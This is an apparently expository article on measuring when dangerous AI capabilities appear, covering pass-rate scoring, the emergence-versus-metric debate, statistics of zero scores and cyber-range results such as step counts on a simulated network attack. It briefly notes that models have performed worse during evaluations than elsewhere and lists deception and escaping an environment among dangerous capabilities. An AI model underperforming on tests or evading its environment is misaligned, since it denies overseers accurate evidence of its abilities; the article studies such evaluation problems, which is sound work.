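# Measuring the Onset of Dangerous AI Capabilities with Latent Trait Models

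## Dangerous capability tests and the question of sudden onset

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies and outside auditors run these tests on large language models, and usually report the percentage of tasks a model passed. This percentage can stay near zero for several generations of models and then rise steeply within months. Part of the rise may come from the scoring, which can count a near miss as a failure, and part from a real change in the models. Researchers in educational testing have worked for decades on a related problem, how to use right and wrong answers to estimate an ability that can't be observed directly, and their methods have begun to be applied to AI.

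In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) distinguished dangerous capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, from alignment evaluations, which test what it is inclined to do. Passing a capability test therefore doesn't show that a model is inclined to use the capability. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, deception, and the ability to escape its environment and pay for computers to run on. As a rule of thumb, they proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that the model itself applies them harmfully.

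### From tasks to a table of results

The capture-the-flag challenge is a common exercise in cybersecurity. Testers set up a computer system with a weakness and hide a short string of text, the flag, where only someone who has exploited the weakness can read it. The model gets a command line and passes if it returns the flag. Google's testers gave early Gemini models a range of these challenges. According to *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on those models, the stronger ones solved various entry-level challenges, but all the models struggled with challenges that required longer exploration and planning.

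Biological capabilities are harder to test directly, because no responsible tester will have a model help make a real weapon. A cheap substitute is an exam of what the model knows, such as the WMDP benchmark, which has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a more expensive substitute, the threat simulation, in which novices work through a harmless imitation of the core steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without. Testers then measure how much the model raises the success rate. A simulation comes closer than an exam to measuring what a person could do with the model, but it takes human participants and a lot of time.

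Each question or task in a test is an item. The pass rate is the share of items, or of attempts at one item, that a model completes successfully. Every pass rate summarizes part of a response matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per item. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, treats this table as the common form of all AI evaluation. An entry may be a pass or fail, a fraction (the share of repeated attempts that succeeded, or partial credit), or a blank where nobody ran the model on the item. For CyBench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, the table in the lab's collection has 8 rows and 40 columns. In tasks with many steps, a row should represent a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, because a better scaffold can raise the score of an unchanged model.

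A pass rate is the average of one model's row of results, so it doesn't show which items the model passed. An invented example has three models and four items, where 1 marks a pass.

| Model | Item A | Item B | Item C | Item D | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Large | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 75% |

If the testers had written only items C and D, the pass rates for the small, medium and large models would have been 0%, 0% and 50%. The small and medium models would have looked equally capable, and the large model's capability would have seemed to appear suddenly. In the full table, the medium model scores higher than the small one. It has more of a latent trait, which is a quantity that nobody observes directly and that analysts infer from the pattern of passes and failures. This trait is usually called ability and written as θ.

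Onset is the model scale or date at which models begin to succeed at a dangerous task. In the invented case, the onset for item C falls between the medium and the large model, whatever other items the test contains. Success on easier items is a sign that onset is near, provided that they draw on the same ability as the hard ones, an assumption that needs checking. Shevlane and colleagues asked for dangerous capability tests with a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could follow progress towards a danger threshold before any model reached it.

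### Emergence and the score of zero

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some critical scale, then rises well above that level. They measured scale mainly by training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and parameter count (the number of adjustable numbers inside it). *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), found that this definition is the most used in the academic literature. By definition, nobody could have predicted an emergent ability by extending the trend of the smaller models.

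Arithmetic is the standard example of sudden onset. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the score of OpenAI's GPT-3 stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 2 × 10²² operations (13 billion parameters). The score of Google's LaMDA rose in the same way, but only at 10²³ operations (68 billion parameters). For three-digit addition alone, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) report in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that every version of GPT-3 under 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version got 80%.

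A second case from Wei and colleagues is perhaps more instructive, because experts had drawn a conclusion from the flat part of the curve. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be at fault and proposed a model with a different design. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design as GPT-3, later scored well above chance with about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, showing that the low score had reflected a lack of scale.

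The critical scale for a task is also not fixed. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while LaMDA and GPT-3, both more than twice its size, did not. They suggest that better training data and architectural differences may explain this. If a regulator recorded the compute at which an ability first appeared, the next improvement in training could make that figure obsolete.

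None of these abilities is dangerous, but safety researchers were alarmed that dangerous ones might arrive in the same way. Ganguli and colleagues pointed out that a model's average error over a broad body of text falls smoothly and predictably with scale, while its performance on a particular task can jump suddenly. Developers therefore have good reason to expect a larger model to be better, but little means of telling at what. It could gain harmful abilities that every smaller model lacked. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) called this the "Unexpected Capabilities Problem" and made it one of three grounds for regulating the most advanced models, though they noted that researchers dispute how real the jumps are. The problem also complicates testing. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test weaker models first and forecast the results of the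 next training run, but they listed emergence among the limitations of their proposal.

A test on which every model so far has scored zero gives no warning, for two reasons. First, a model that fails all 40 tasks of a test may still have an average chance of success per task as high as 7%, since a model with that chance would fail all 40 about one time in twenty. An attacker with a hundred independent tries at 7% would almost certainly succeed. Second, even on a test with a million tasks, a score of zero would show only that the model is somewhere below the difficulty of the tasks, so a model on the verge of success would get the same score as one nowhere near it. Wei and colleagues called the tasks that models cannot yet do "prime candidates for future emergence".

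### Why the timing of a reading matters

Developers have tied their precautions to these results. A frontier safety framework is a company's published account of which safeguards each capability level requires. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before releasing a model that reaches its High threshold, and to have safeguards in place even during development for a model that reaches its Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* defines High in cybersecurity as the ability to produce working remote attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or to give meaningful help with stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. Such frameworks have also served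 as a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

If a test detects a dangerous capability too late, the developer releases the model under the weaker safeguards and may be unable to withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues recall that when Meta gave researchers restricted access to the trained parameters, or weights, of its LLaMA model, users posted them on public websites within a week. Timely detection leaves room to act. Gemini 2.5 reached none of Google's critical levels, but *Gemini 2.5* (2025) records a marked rise in the help it could give to cyberattackers, and the company responded by testing more often and speeding up work on countermeasures. Acting on a test result is also disruptive. In August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical cyber threshold. *Pacing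 model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that this evidence and a separate security incident led the company to halt one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and to put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. A false alarm at that level would also cause serious disruption.

### Three questions under one name

Discussions of sudden onset conflate jumps in the test score, in the underlying ability, and in real-world danger. Any of these can happen without the others, and different evidence bears on each.

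Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. A rise of 49 percentage points in three months is abrupt in calendar time, but two measurements do not determine the shape of a curve, and a rise that looks sudden against time may look gradual against compute. The GPT-3 addition figures have the same weakness, because the model that scored 80% was about 13 times the size of the one that scored 8%. To determine whether the onset is sudden, testers need many models at closely spaced scales, all tested with the same items, tools and number of attempts.

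A jump in ability is harder to establish, because a steady rise in ability will produce a jump in score whenever the items have similar difficulty, as items C and D did above. The useful evidence comes from measures that can detect progress short of a pass: the probability a model gives to the right answer, credit for completed subtasks (which some versions of the CyBench results include), or an estimate of θ from items of many difficulties. On six of their emergent tasks, Wei and colleagues found that the probability of the right answer was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary score was flat. This fits the later argument that emergence is largely a product of the metric, but they thought the choice of metric was at most part of the explanation, since many classification tasks also show jumps. Evidence from inside the model could also help. Berti and colleagues argue that an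 ability is most convincingly emergent when researchers can find a compact internal mechanism that explains it, and they note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' catalogue have never been tested this way.

Scores can also lag behind ability. Shevlane and colleagues cite GPT-3, which had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step could greatly improve its performance. A score may therefore jump when someone finds a better prompt, even if the model has not changed. Bengio and colleagues add that models in experiments have sometimes performed worse during evaluations than in other settings. Claims about a model's ability need evidence that the testers tried hard to draw it out.

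Danger depends not only on the model but also on who has access to it, what tools they can attach, how well defenders have prepared, and whether the remaining steps of an attack are difficult for other reasons. A leak of the weights can raise the danger overnight without changing the model's ability. Conversely, a real jump in a model's biological knowledge may add little danger if attackers are held back by a lack of laboratory skill. Exam scores are weak evidence of danger compared with threat simulations and records of actual attacks. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a guide to test design, therefore requires any capability threshold to come with an explanation of why a model at that level makes the threat more likely to materialise.

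That justification has been hard to provide. Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but that these results are not enough to argue that the risk is high. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to get better evidence. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, July version) states that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a risk threshold.

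## How pass/fail scoring turns steady improvement into a jump

The Last Ones is a simulated attack on a corporate network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps in sequence, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while the newer Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps rose by more than a third, but if only finished attacks count, the improvement looks like the sudden appearance of a new ability.

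### When every step must succeed

Requiring every step to succeed is enough to produce this kind of difference. Suppose a model has the same probability p of succeeding at each of 32 steps, independently of the other steps. Its probability of completing the task is then p³². The table gives this probability for four hypothetical models. The second column assumes that an attempt ends at the first failed step.

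| Success per step | Average steps completed | Whole task, one attempt | At least one success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | about 1% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | over 99.9% |

The error rate per step halves from the first row to the second, halves again in the third, and falls by a little more than half in the fourth. The average number of steps rises at a fairly even pace. The pass rate for a single attempt is near zero for the first two models, and testers who gave each of them ten attempts would most likely report no passes for either. The fourth model passes more often than it fails.

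Neither assumption holds for real tasks. If the steps share a cause of failure, p³² underestimates the whole-task success rate. Suppose half of a model's attempts start with a good plan and succeed at every step, while the other half start with a poor plan and succeed at each step 80% of the time. Success per step averages 90%, as in the second row, but the model completes the task in about 50% of attempts, not 3.4%. In the extreme case, where all the steps succeed or fail together, the whole-task rate equals the per-step rate whatever the task's length.

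Steps of unequal difficulty have the opposite effect. A model that succeeds 99% of the time at 31 steps and 1% of the time at the remaining one averages 96% per step. If the steps were equally difficult, this average would give a pass rate of about 27%, but the actual rate is 0.7%. If the model's successor masters the hard step, the pass rate rises to over 70%, and the jump reflects a real and rather sudden change in one skill. A jump on a long task can therefore come from steady progress or from a sudden change like this one. To tell which, testers need to know where each attempt failed.

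### Cutting a graded result at a threshold

A task with only one step can show a jump too. Many multiple-choice tests give credit when the model assigns its highest probability to the right option. If a question has two options and successive models assign the right one probabilities of 40%, 45%, 49%, 51% and 55%, their scores on that question are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a score Z changes smoothly with scale, but the share of successes can change sharply because testers count a success only when Z exceeds a threshold τ.

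How sharply the pass rate rises depends on how much the questions differ. Suppose a model's scores on a test's questions form a bell curve, and the centre moves up by one standard deviation with each generation of models. If the centre starts three standard deviations below the pass threshold, successive generations have pass rates of 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. If the curve is half as wide but moves at the same speed, the rise from 2% to 98% takes two generations instead of four.

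ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and it gives credit for partial progress. It covers 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The lower levels include making the program crash, and the highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker hijack the target. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). With partial progress counted, Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable model with downloadable weights. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models achieved it on an average of 20. If the testers had counted only arbitrary code execution, Kimi K3 would have scored zero, the same as a model with no skill at all.

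### What a score of zero can rule out

As noted earlier, a model that scores zero on 40 tasks could still have a success rate of about 7%. This figure comes from a general formula. A model that succeeds with probability P fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − P)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for P gives the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with n failures. This limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. It is about 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. After ten failures, the approximation gives 30% and the exact limit is 26%, so Opus 4.6's ten failures on The Last Ones did not rule out a success rate of 20%.

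Detecting a very low pass rate by running more attempts is expensive. The first model in the table, with 80% success per step, would need about 3,800 attempts to have a 95% chance of passing at least once. A run of The Last Ones with Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). At that price, 3,800 attempts would cost over $300,000. For $850, testers could run ten attempts, count the steps completed in each, and learn that the model usually fails around the fifth step.

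### Counting a success if any attempt works

Testers often give a model several tries at a task and count it as solved if at least one works. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines Pass@k as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k separate runs. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability P, the chance of solving a task is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ, which gives the last column of the table.

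More attempts make the onset appear earlier. On the 32-step task, a model needs 97.9% success per step to have an even chance of passing in one attempt. With ten attempts it needs 91.9%, and with a hundred about 86%. Two testers who use different values of k could therefore date the onset to different generations of the same model series. These figures also assume that attempts are independent. If a model's 3.4% pass rate comes from a few tasks that it always solves and many that it never solves, nine more attempts at each task will not raise that rate.

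The right count depends on the threat. Someone looking for a flaw in a copy of a program on their own computer can fail a thousand times without anyone noticing, so any success counts. An intruder in a defended network may get only one try before an alarm goes off. The Last Ones has no active defenders and AISI doesn't penalize actions that would trigger an alert, so completion rates on it are a better guide to attacks on weakly defended networks than on well-defended ones.

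A larger computing budget works much like extra attempts, because an agent with budget left can notice a failed step and try again. Testers usually set the budget in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. AISI found that models solved about 8% of its cyber tasks only when given a larger budget.

### The 2023 experiments on metrics and resolution

The idea that scoring might explain emergence came to prominence in 2023, when the debate was about models such as GPT-3 and LaMDA. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the choice of metric was the main cause of the jumps that Wei and colleagues had catalogued, with small test sets as a secondary cause. They started from the finding that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the model grows. As an illustration, they assumed that a model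 with N parameters gets a given token right with probability

p = exp(−(c/N)ᵃ),

where c and a are positive constants. If an answer has L tokens, all of them have to be right, and errors are independent, the model gets full marks with probability pᴸ. If the score is instead the number of tokens that someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer (the token edit distance), its expected value is about L(1 − p), which changes in step with p.

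In this formula, raising p to the power L has the same effect as dividing N by L^(1/a). A longer answer therefore moves the whole curve to the right on a graph with a logarithmic axis for model size, without changing its shape. The rise then occurs at larger model sizes, so more of the flat part falls within the range of models that researchers have tested.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested the idea on four GPT-3 family models, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When answers of four or five digits had to be exactly right, performance jumped as models grew. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, it rose smoothly. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model gave exactly right answers more often than chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as pᴸ predicts. The main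 weakness, as in the GPT-3 addition results described earlier, is that there were few models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next.

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, uses 39 preferred metrics, and at most 5 of them showed possible emergence. In a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, over 92% appeared under either exact string match or the multiple-choice rule that credits only the top option. But if those two metrics also supplied most of BIG-Bench's results, most of the jumps would fall under them whatever the cause. A more direct test used tasks on which LaMDA had jumped under the multiple-choice rule. The jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored these tasks by the Brier score, which for a two-way outcome is the squared gap between 1 and the probability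 that the model gave to the right answer.

The researchers also deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt change. One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. As the autoencoders got larger, their average reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply. Other networks classified handwritten digits and characters. Their accuracy on single images improved gradually, but their scores seemed to jump when a pass required classifying several images in a row correctly.

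The image experiments show that a scoring rule can create a jump, but not that one did so in any particular language model. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some claimed emergent abilities appeared to be mirages, but they did not claim that language models can't have emergent abilities. They also acknowledged that the independence assumption is false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a later review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all.

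There is also a practical objection to smoother metrics, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised soon afterwards in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Someone who needs exact answers wants to know when the model will start giving them, and can't learn that from a smoother metric. The objection is stronger for dangerous tasks, where the completed attack does the damage. Hu and colleagues kept the pass/fail rule and tried to measure very small probabilities of passing directly. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt a question repeatedly until it passes once or twice, then divides the passes by the attempts. With a cap of 100,000 attempts, they found that small models that appeared to score zero were succeeding about once in 100,000 tries, and that this rate rose steadily with model size.

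They trained two series of models, from 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters. If success follows the same kind of formula as p above, then log(−log P) plotted against log N is a straight line. They fitted such curves to the models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and extended them to the largest. For one series, on a test of writing short programs, they predicted a pass rate of 5.987% and measured 5.990%. Their other three predictions were off by 2% to 19% of the measured value. They also extrapolated only a short way, to a model 1.6 times the size of the largest one used in the fit.

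Hu and colleagues also proved that if the success rate at each step of a task follows the formula, the success rate of the whole task cannot accelerate beyond the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall success. Multi-step scoring can therefore explain why a rise comes late, but on five of eight unusual pattern-following tasks the rise did accelerate in this way, so they had to look for another cause.

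PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing almost never succeeds, since on a multiple-choice test lucky guesses would outnumber real successes. For agent tasks the obstacle is cost, since 100,000 attempts at The Last Ones, at $85 each, would cost $8.5 million.

### Steps and completions on The Last Ones

Counting steps is a practical alternative, and by the summer of 2026 the two government institutes had published both step counts and completions for enough models to allow a comparison. The completion rates in the last column of the table are calculated from the observed averages, assuming that all 32 steps are equally difficult and independent.

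| Model | Average steps, of 32 | Full completions | Completion rate expected from equal, independent steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | 0 of 10 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 | 22% |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 | 25% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 22 | 3 of 10 | 46% |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two | 80% |

The simple model correctly predicts the general pattern of few or no completions up to about the middle of the chain and then a steep rise. But every observed rate is below the expected one. With so few attempts, each gap could be due to chance, but the fact that all the gaps are in the same direction suggests that some of the later steps are harder than the earlier ones, or that attempts ran out of budget before the end. The Mythos Preview figures also support this. If three of its ten attempts reached step 32 and the average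 was 22, the seven failures must have averaged about 18 steps. If all steps were equally hard, the failed attempts would have stopped earlier, at about step 13 on average.

GLM-5.2 is a clearer example of a model meeting an obstacle, as it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that such a record does not show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or could not sustain a long plan. The difference matters for onset because, if only one skill is missing, the next model could have it and the rest of the chain could come within reach at once.

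Kimi K3 completed the attack once in ten attempts and Opus 4.6 never did, but that difference is not statistically significant, and their average progress differs by one step. A rule that dated onset by the first completion would nevertheless count Kimi K3 as having the capability and Opus 4.6 as lacking it. The rule has some merit, because one completion proves that a model can carry out the whole attack, which no average can prove. From Kimi K3's single success, UK AISI / CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own, given initial access and instructions to do so. But Opus 4.6 may also have had that ability in February, and ten attempts were too few to find out.

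Small numbers of attempts also make it hard to compare versions of one model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the April version. A result of 3 in 10 is compatible with any true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the doubling alone is weak evidence of improvement. Stronger evidence is that the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts in the same report and in 2 of 10 in an earlier one, which The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* covered. That difference is too small to show a trend.

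The step count is losing its advantage over the completion rate for the strongest models. A model that averages 28.5 out of 32 steps has few left to gain, while a completion rate of 60% or 70% can still rise considerably.

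## Jumps that remain under continuous scores

On some tests, performance still jumps under a continuous score, so scoring does not fully explain sudden onset. The evidence comes mostly from small models and multiple-choice questions, and it points to several causes.

### A threshold in training loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. This loss is a model's average error at predicting the next token of text during pretraining, the main stage of training. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and ran 12 tests on the copies. On eight tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at the level of guessing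 until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were MMLU (14,042 four-option exam questions in subjects such as law and computer science), a similar Chinese test called C-Eval, and two sets of maths word problems, one in English and one in Chinese.

At equal loss, the three models got about the same scores whatever their size. This helps explain why the critical scale for a task isn't fixed. A small model trained on more text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less, so it can cross the threshold at a smaller size.

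Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval in two continuous ways. The probability of the right option stayed flat until the same threshold and then rose. The Brier score, which sums the squared gaps between probability and outcome over all the options, improved earlier, but it can improve without the model knowing more answers. Suppose the right answers are spread evenly over four letters and a model always puts its full probability on option A. It scores 0 on a quarter of the questions and 2 on the rest, an average of 1.5, where lower is better. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, half as much, though it is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A score must be below 0.75 to beat guessing, and the models' scores fell that low only after the threshold.

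The same point weakens one of the experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, in which jumps disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues calculated that only the largest model did better than guessing on those four tasks. But this rebuttal is less secure than their own experiment, because they had to assume how Schaeffer and colleagues had normalised the scores.

Scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2, so the threshold is a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Frequent testing would detect the start of this rise, which extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would miss.

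One possible explanation is that a model has to learn the multiple-choice format before it can show what it knows. But scores on a reading comprehension test with a similar format improved from the start, and Du and colleagues think the difficulty of the questions explains the difference. They marked the maths problems by exact match and did not try a continuous score, so the scoring could still explain the threshold there. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their experiment, because losses on different training texts are not comparable.

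### Easy and hard questions that cancel out

An average score can also stay flat because two opposite trends cancel out. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, ran 56 models on six multiple-choice tests with known jumps. They sorted the questions by how well the models below the jump had done on them. On the easiest questions, performance rose and fell (an inverted U) as training compute increased, then rose steadily. On the hardest, it fell and then recovered (a U). The invented figures below show how these trends can produce a jump on a four-option test with equal numbers of easy and hard questions.

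| Model generation | Probability of right answer, easy questions | Probability of right answer, hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| 3 | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| 4 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 75% | 55% | 65% |

The average score stays at the level of guessing for three generations, even though scores on both halves of the test are changing. It rises steeply once both halves improve together. The score is already continuous, so a finer metric would not remove the jump, but splitting the questions by difficulty shows the changes that come before it.

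Wu and Lo suggest that hard questions often contain a distractor, a simpler question that models learn to answer first. One MMLU question asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface: frequency, wavelength, all of these or none of these. Pythia is a family of open research models trained on identical text. Its 70-million-parameter version gave the right answer, none, a probability of 11%, the 160-million version 2%, and the 1-billion version 18%. For easy questions they suggest that models of middling size overfit, meaning that they become too sensitive to accidents of the training data, and that still larger ones recover. Asked which food is made from cacao seeds, the same three models gave chocolate 37%, 71% and 32%. (Questions like these also violate an assumption of most ability scales, that a more able model is always more likely to pass.)

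These are examples chosen to illustrate the pattern, and sorting the questions by difficulty may have produced part of it. If small models tend to guess the same way, the questions where that guess is right will count as easy, and their advantage will disappear when larger models stop guessing that way. But the sorting doesn't always produce these curves, since Wu and Lo did not find them on three tests without emergence.

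Which jumps remain also depends on the choice of continuous score. Wu and Lo mainly used the right option's share of the total probability given to the listed options. With this score, the jump disappeared on Persian-QA, a test of question answering in Persian, but remained on MMLU and on an arithmetic test. With the raw probability of the right option, only the MMLU jump remained. The raw probability tracked accuracy less closely, so it is not clearly the better measure.

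Wu and Lo fitted the easy and hard questions separately, using only models below the jump, and projected a rise on MMLU that a standard S-shaped curve missed. They had located the jump by eye before deciding which models to leave out, so this wasn't a true forecast. One version of the MMLU projection failed with a lower cutoff.

### Training runs that differ only by chance

Researchers usually train one model at each size, so they can't tell whether a difference between two sizes comes from size or from chance. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the training many times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a network's starting values and other random choices in training. In one experiment they trained 200 small models at each size on sums up to 35 digits long, then tested them on 40-digit sums. At many sizes the models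 fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly could not.

Exact-match scoring could have created this split, so Zhao and colleagues also took the model's largest loss on any token of each answer and averaged it over all the sums. This error score has no cutoff, and the two groups still appeared.

As the models grew, the share of successful runs and the average accuracy rose mostly gradually, but the most common result jumped. A developer who dates onset by training one model at each size will therefore see a sudden jump, and the size at which it appears will depend partly on luck. Suppose the chance of a successful run at five successive sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The first success will come before the third size in 37% of cases, and after it or never in about 31%.

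One change was abrupt even across the whole population of runs. Highly successful models first appeared when the networks reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (the units that select which earlier tokens to use). The skill does seem to require a minimum network size, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues took two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and reset their final layers to random values. They did this 80 times and continued training on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% accuracy and a group at 25% or more. The loss also split, and a statistical test rejected a single cluster (p < 0.001). The larger model's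 runs all ended around 25% or higher.

But guessing would score 25%. The successful runs had mostly relearned how to reply with a valid option, which is a poor stand-in for a dangerous skill. A grammar experiment is more convincing. Small models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a shortcut that moves the first auxiliary verb. On sentences where the rules differ, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100%, while some followed the shortcut and scored 0%. The models' losses again fell into two groups.

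These experiments also offer another explanation for U-shaped curves. On a counting task, average accuracy fell and then recovered as the networks got wider. The successful runs kept improving, but the average fell at first because runs became less likely to succeed.

### Sudden changes during training

A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), found the same randomness in when abilities appear during a training run. It used ten seeds for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared sharply, when a model learned which tokens to attend to for the task.

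Abrupt changes can still be predictable. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. According to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), the number of training updates before they appear follows a simple formula,

U = e^α × B^β × C^γ,

where B is the batch size (the number of text passages per update) and C is the length of each passage. The fitted exponents, β ≈ −0.47 and γ ≈ −0.59, mean that doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the length cuts it by about a third. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation, and the timing differed little between seeds. There were only three seeds, however, and copying a repeated pattern is a much simpler skill than those that safety testers worry about.

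Some researchers describe such changes as phase transitions, the physics term for abrupt changes of state, such as water turning to steam. Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, trained a 3.6-million-parameter model to write Shakespeare one character at a time, using five random seeds. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is normally one pass through the training text), the average length of the model's correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters. The variety of misspelled words peaked and then collapsed. The training loss did not change suddenly.

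The scoring objection probably still applies to Hong and Hong's measures, although they present them as continuous and therefore safe from it. A word counted as correct only if it matched one in the training text letter for letter. They also normally had the model output its most likely character at each step, which can turn a small shift in probabilities into a different word. Their result is weaker evidence than the loss measurements by Zhao and colleagues, and they acknowledge that it covers one model and one dataset.

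Recent reviews differ in emphasis. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, presented the choice of metric as the challenge to emergence but didn't discuss the evidence against that challenge. A month later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* pointed to sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in models' internal representations. It left open which changes in behaviour reflect a change in the underlying mechanism.

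### How often large jumps occur

Google DeepMind's safety plan depends partly on large jumps being rare. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) calls this assumption "approximate continuity", meaning that general capabilities will not jump if compute, data and research effort grow gradually. The assumption doesn't rule out rapid progress in calendar time, since automated research could make all these inputs grow very fast.

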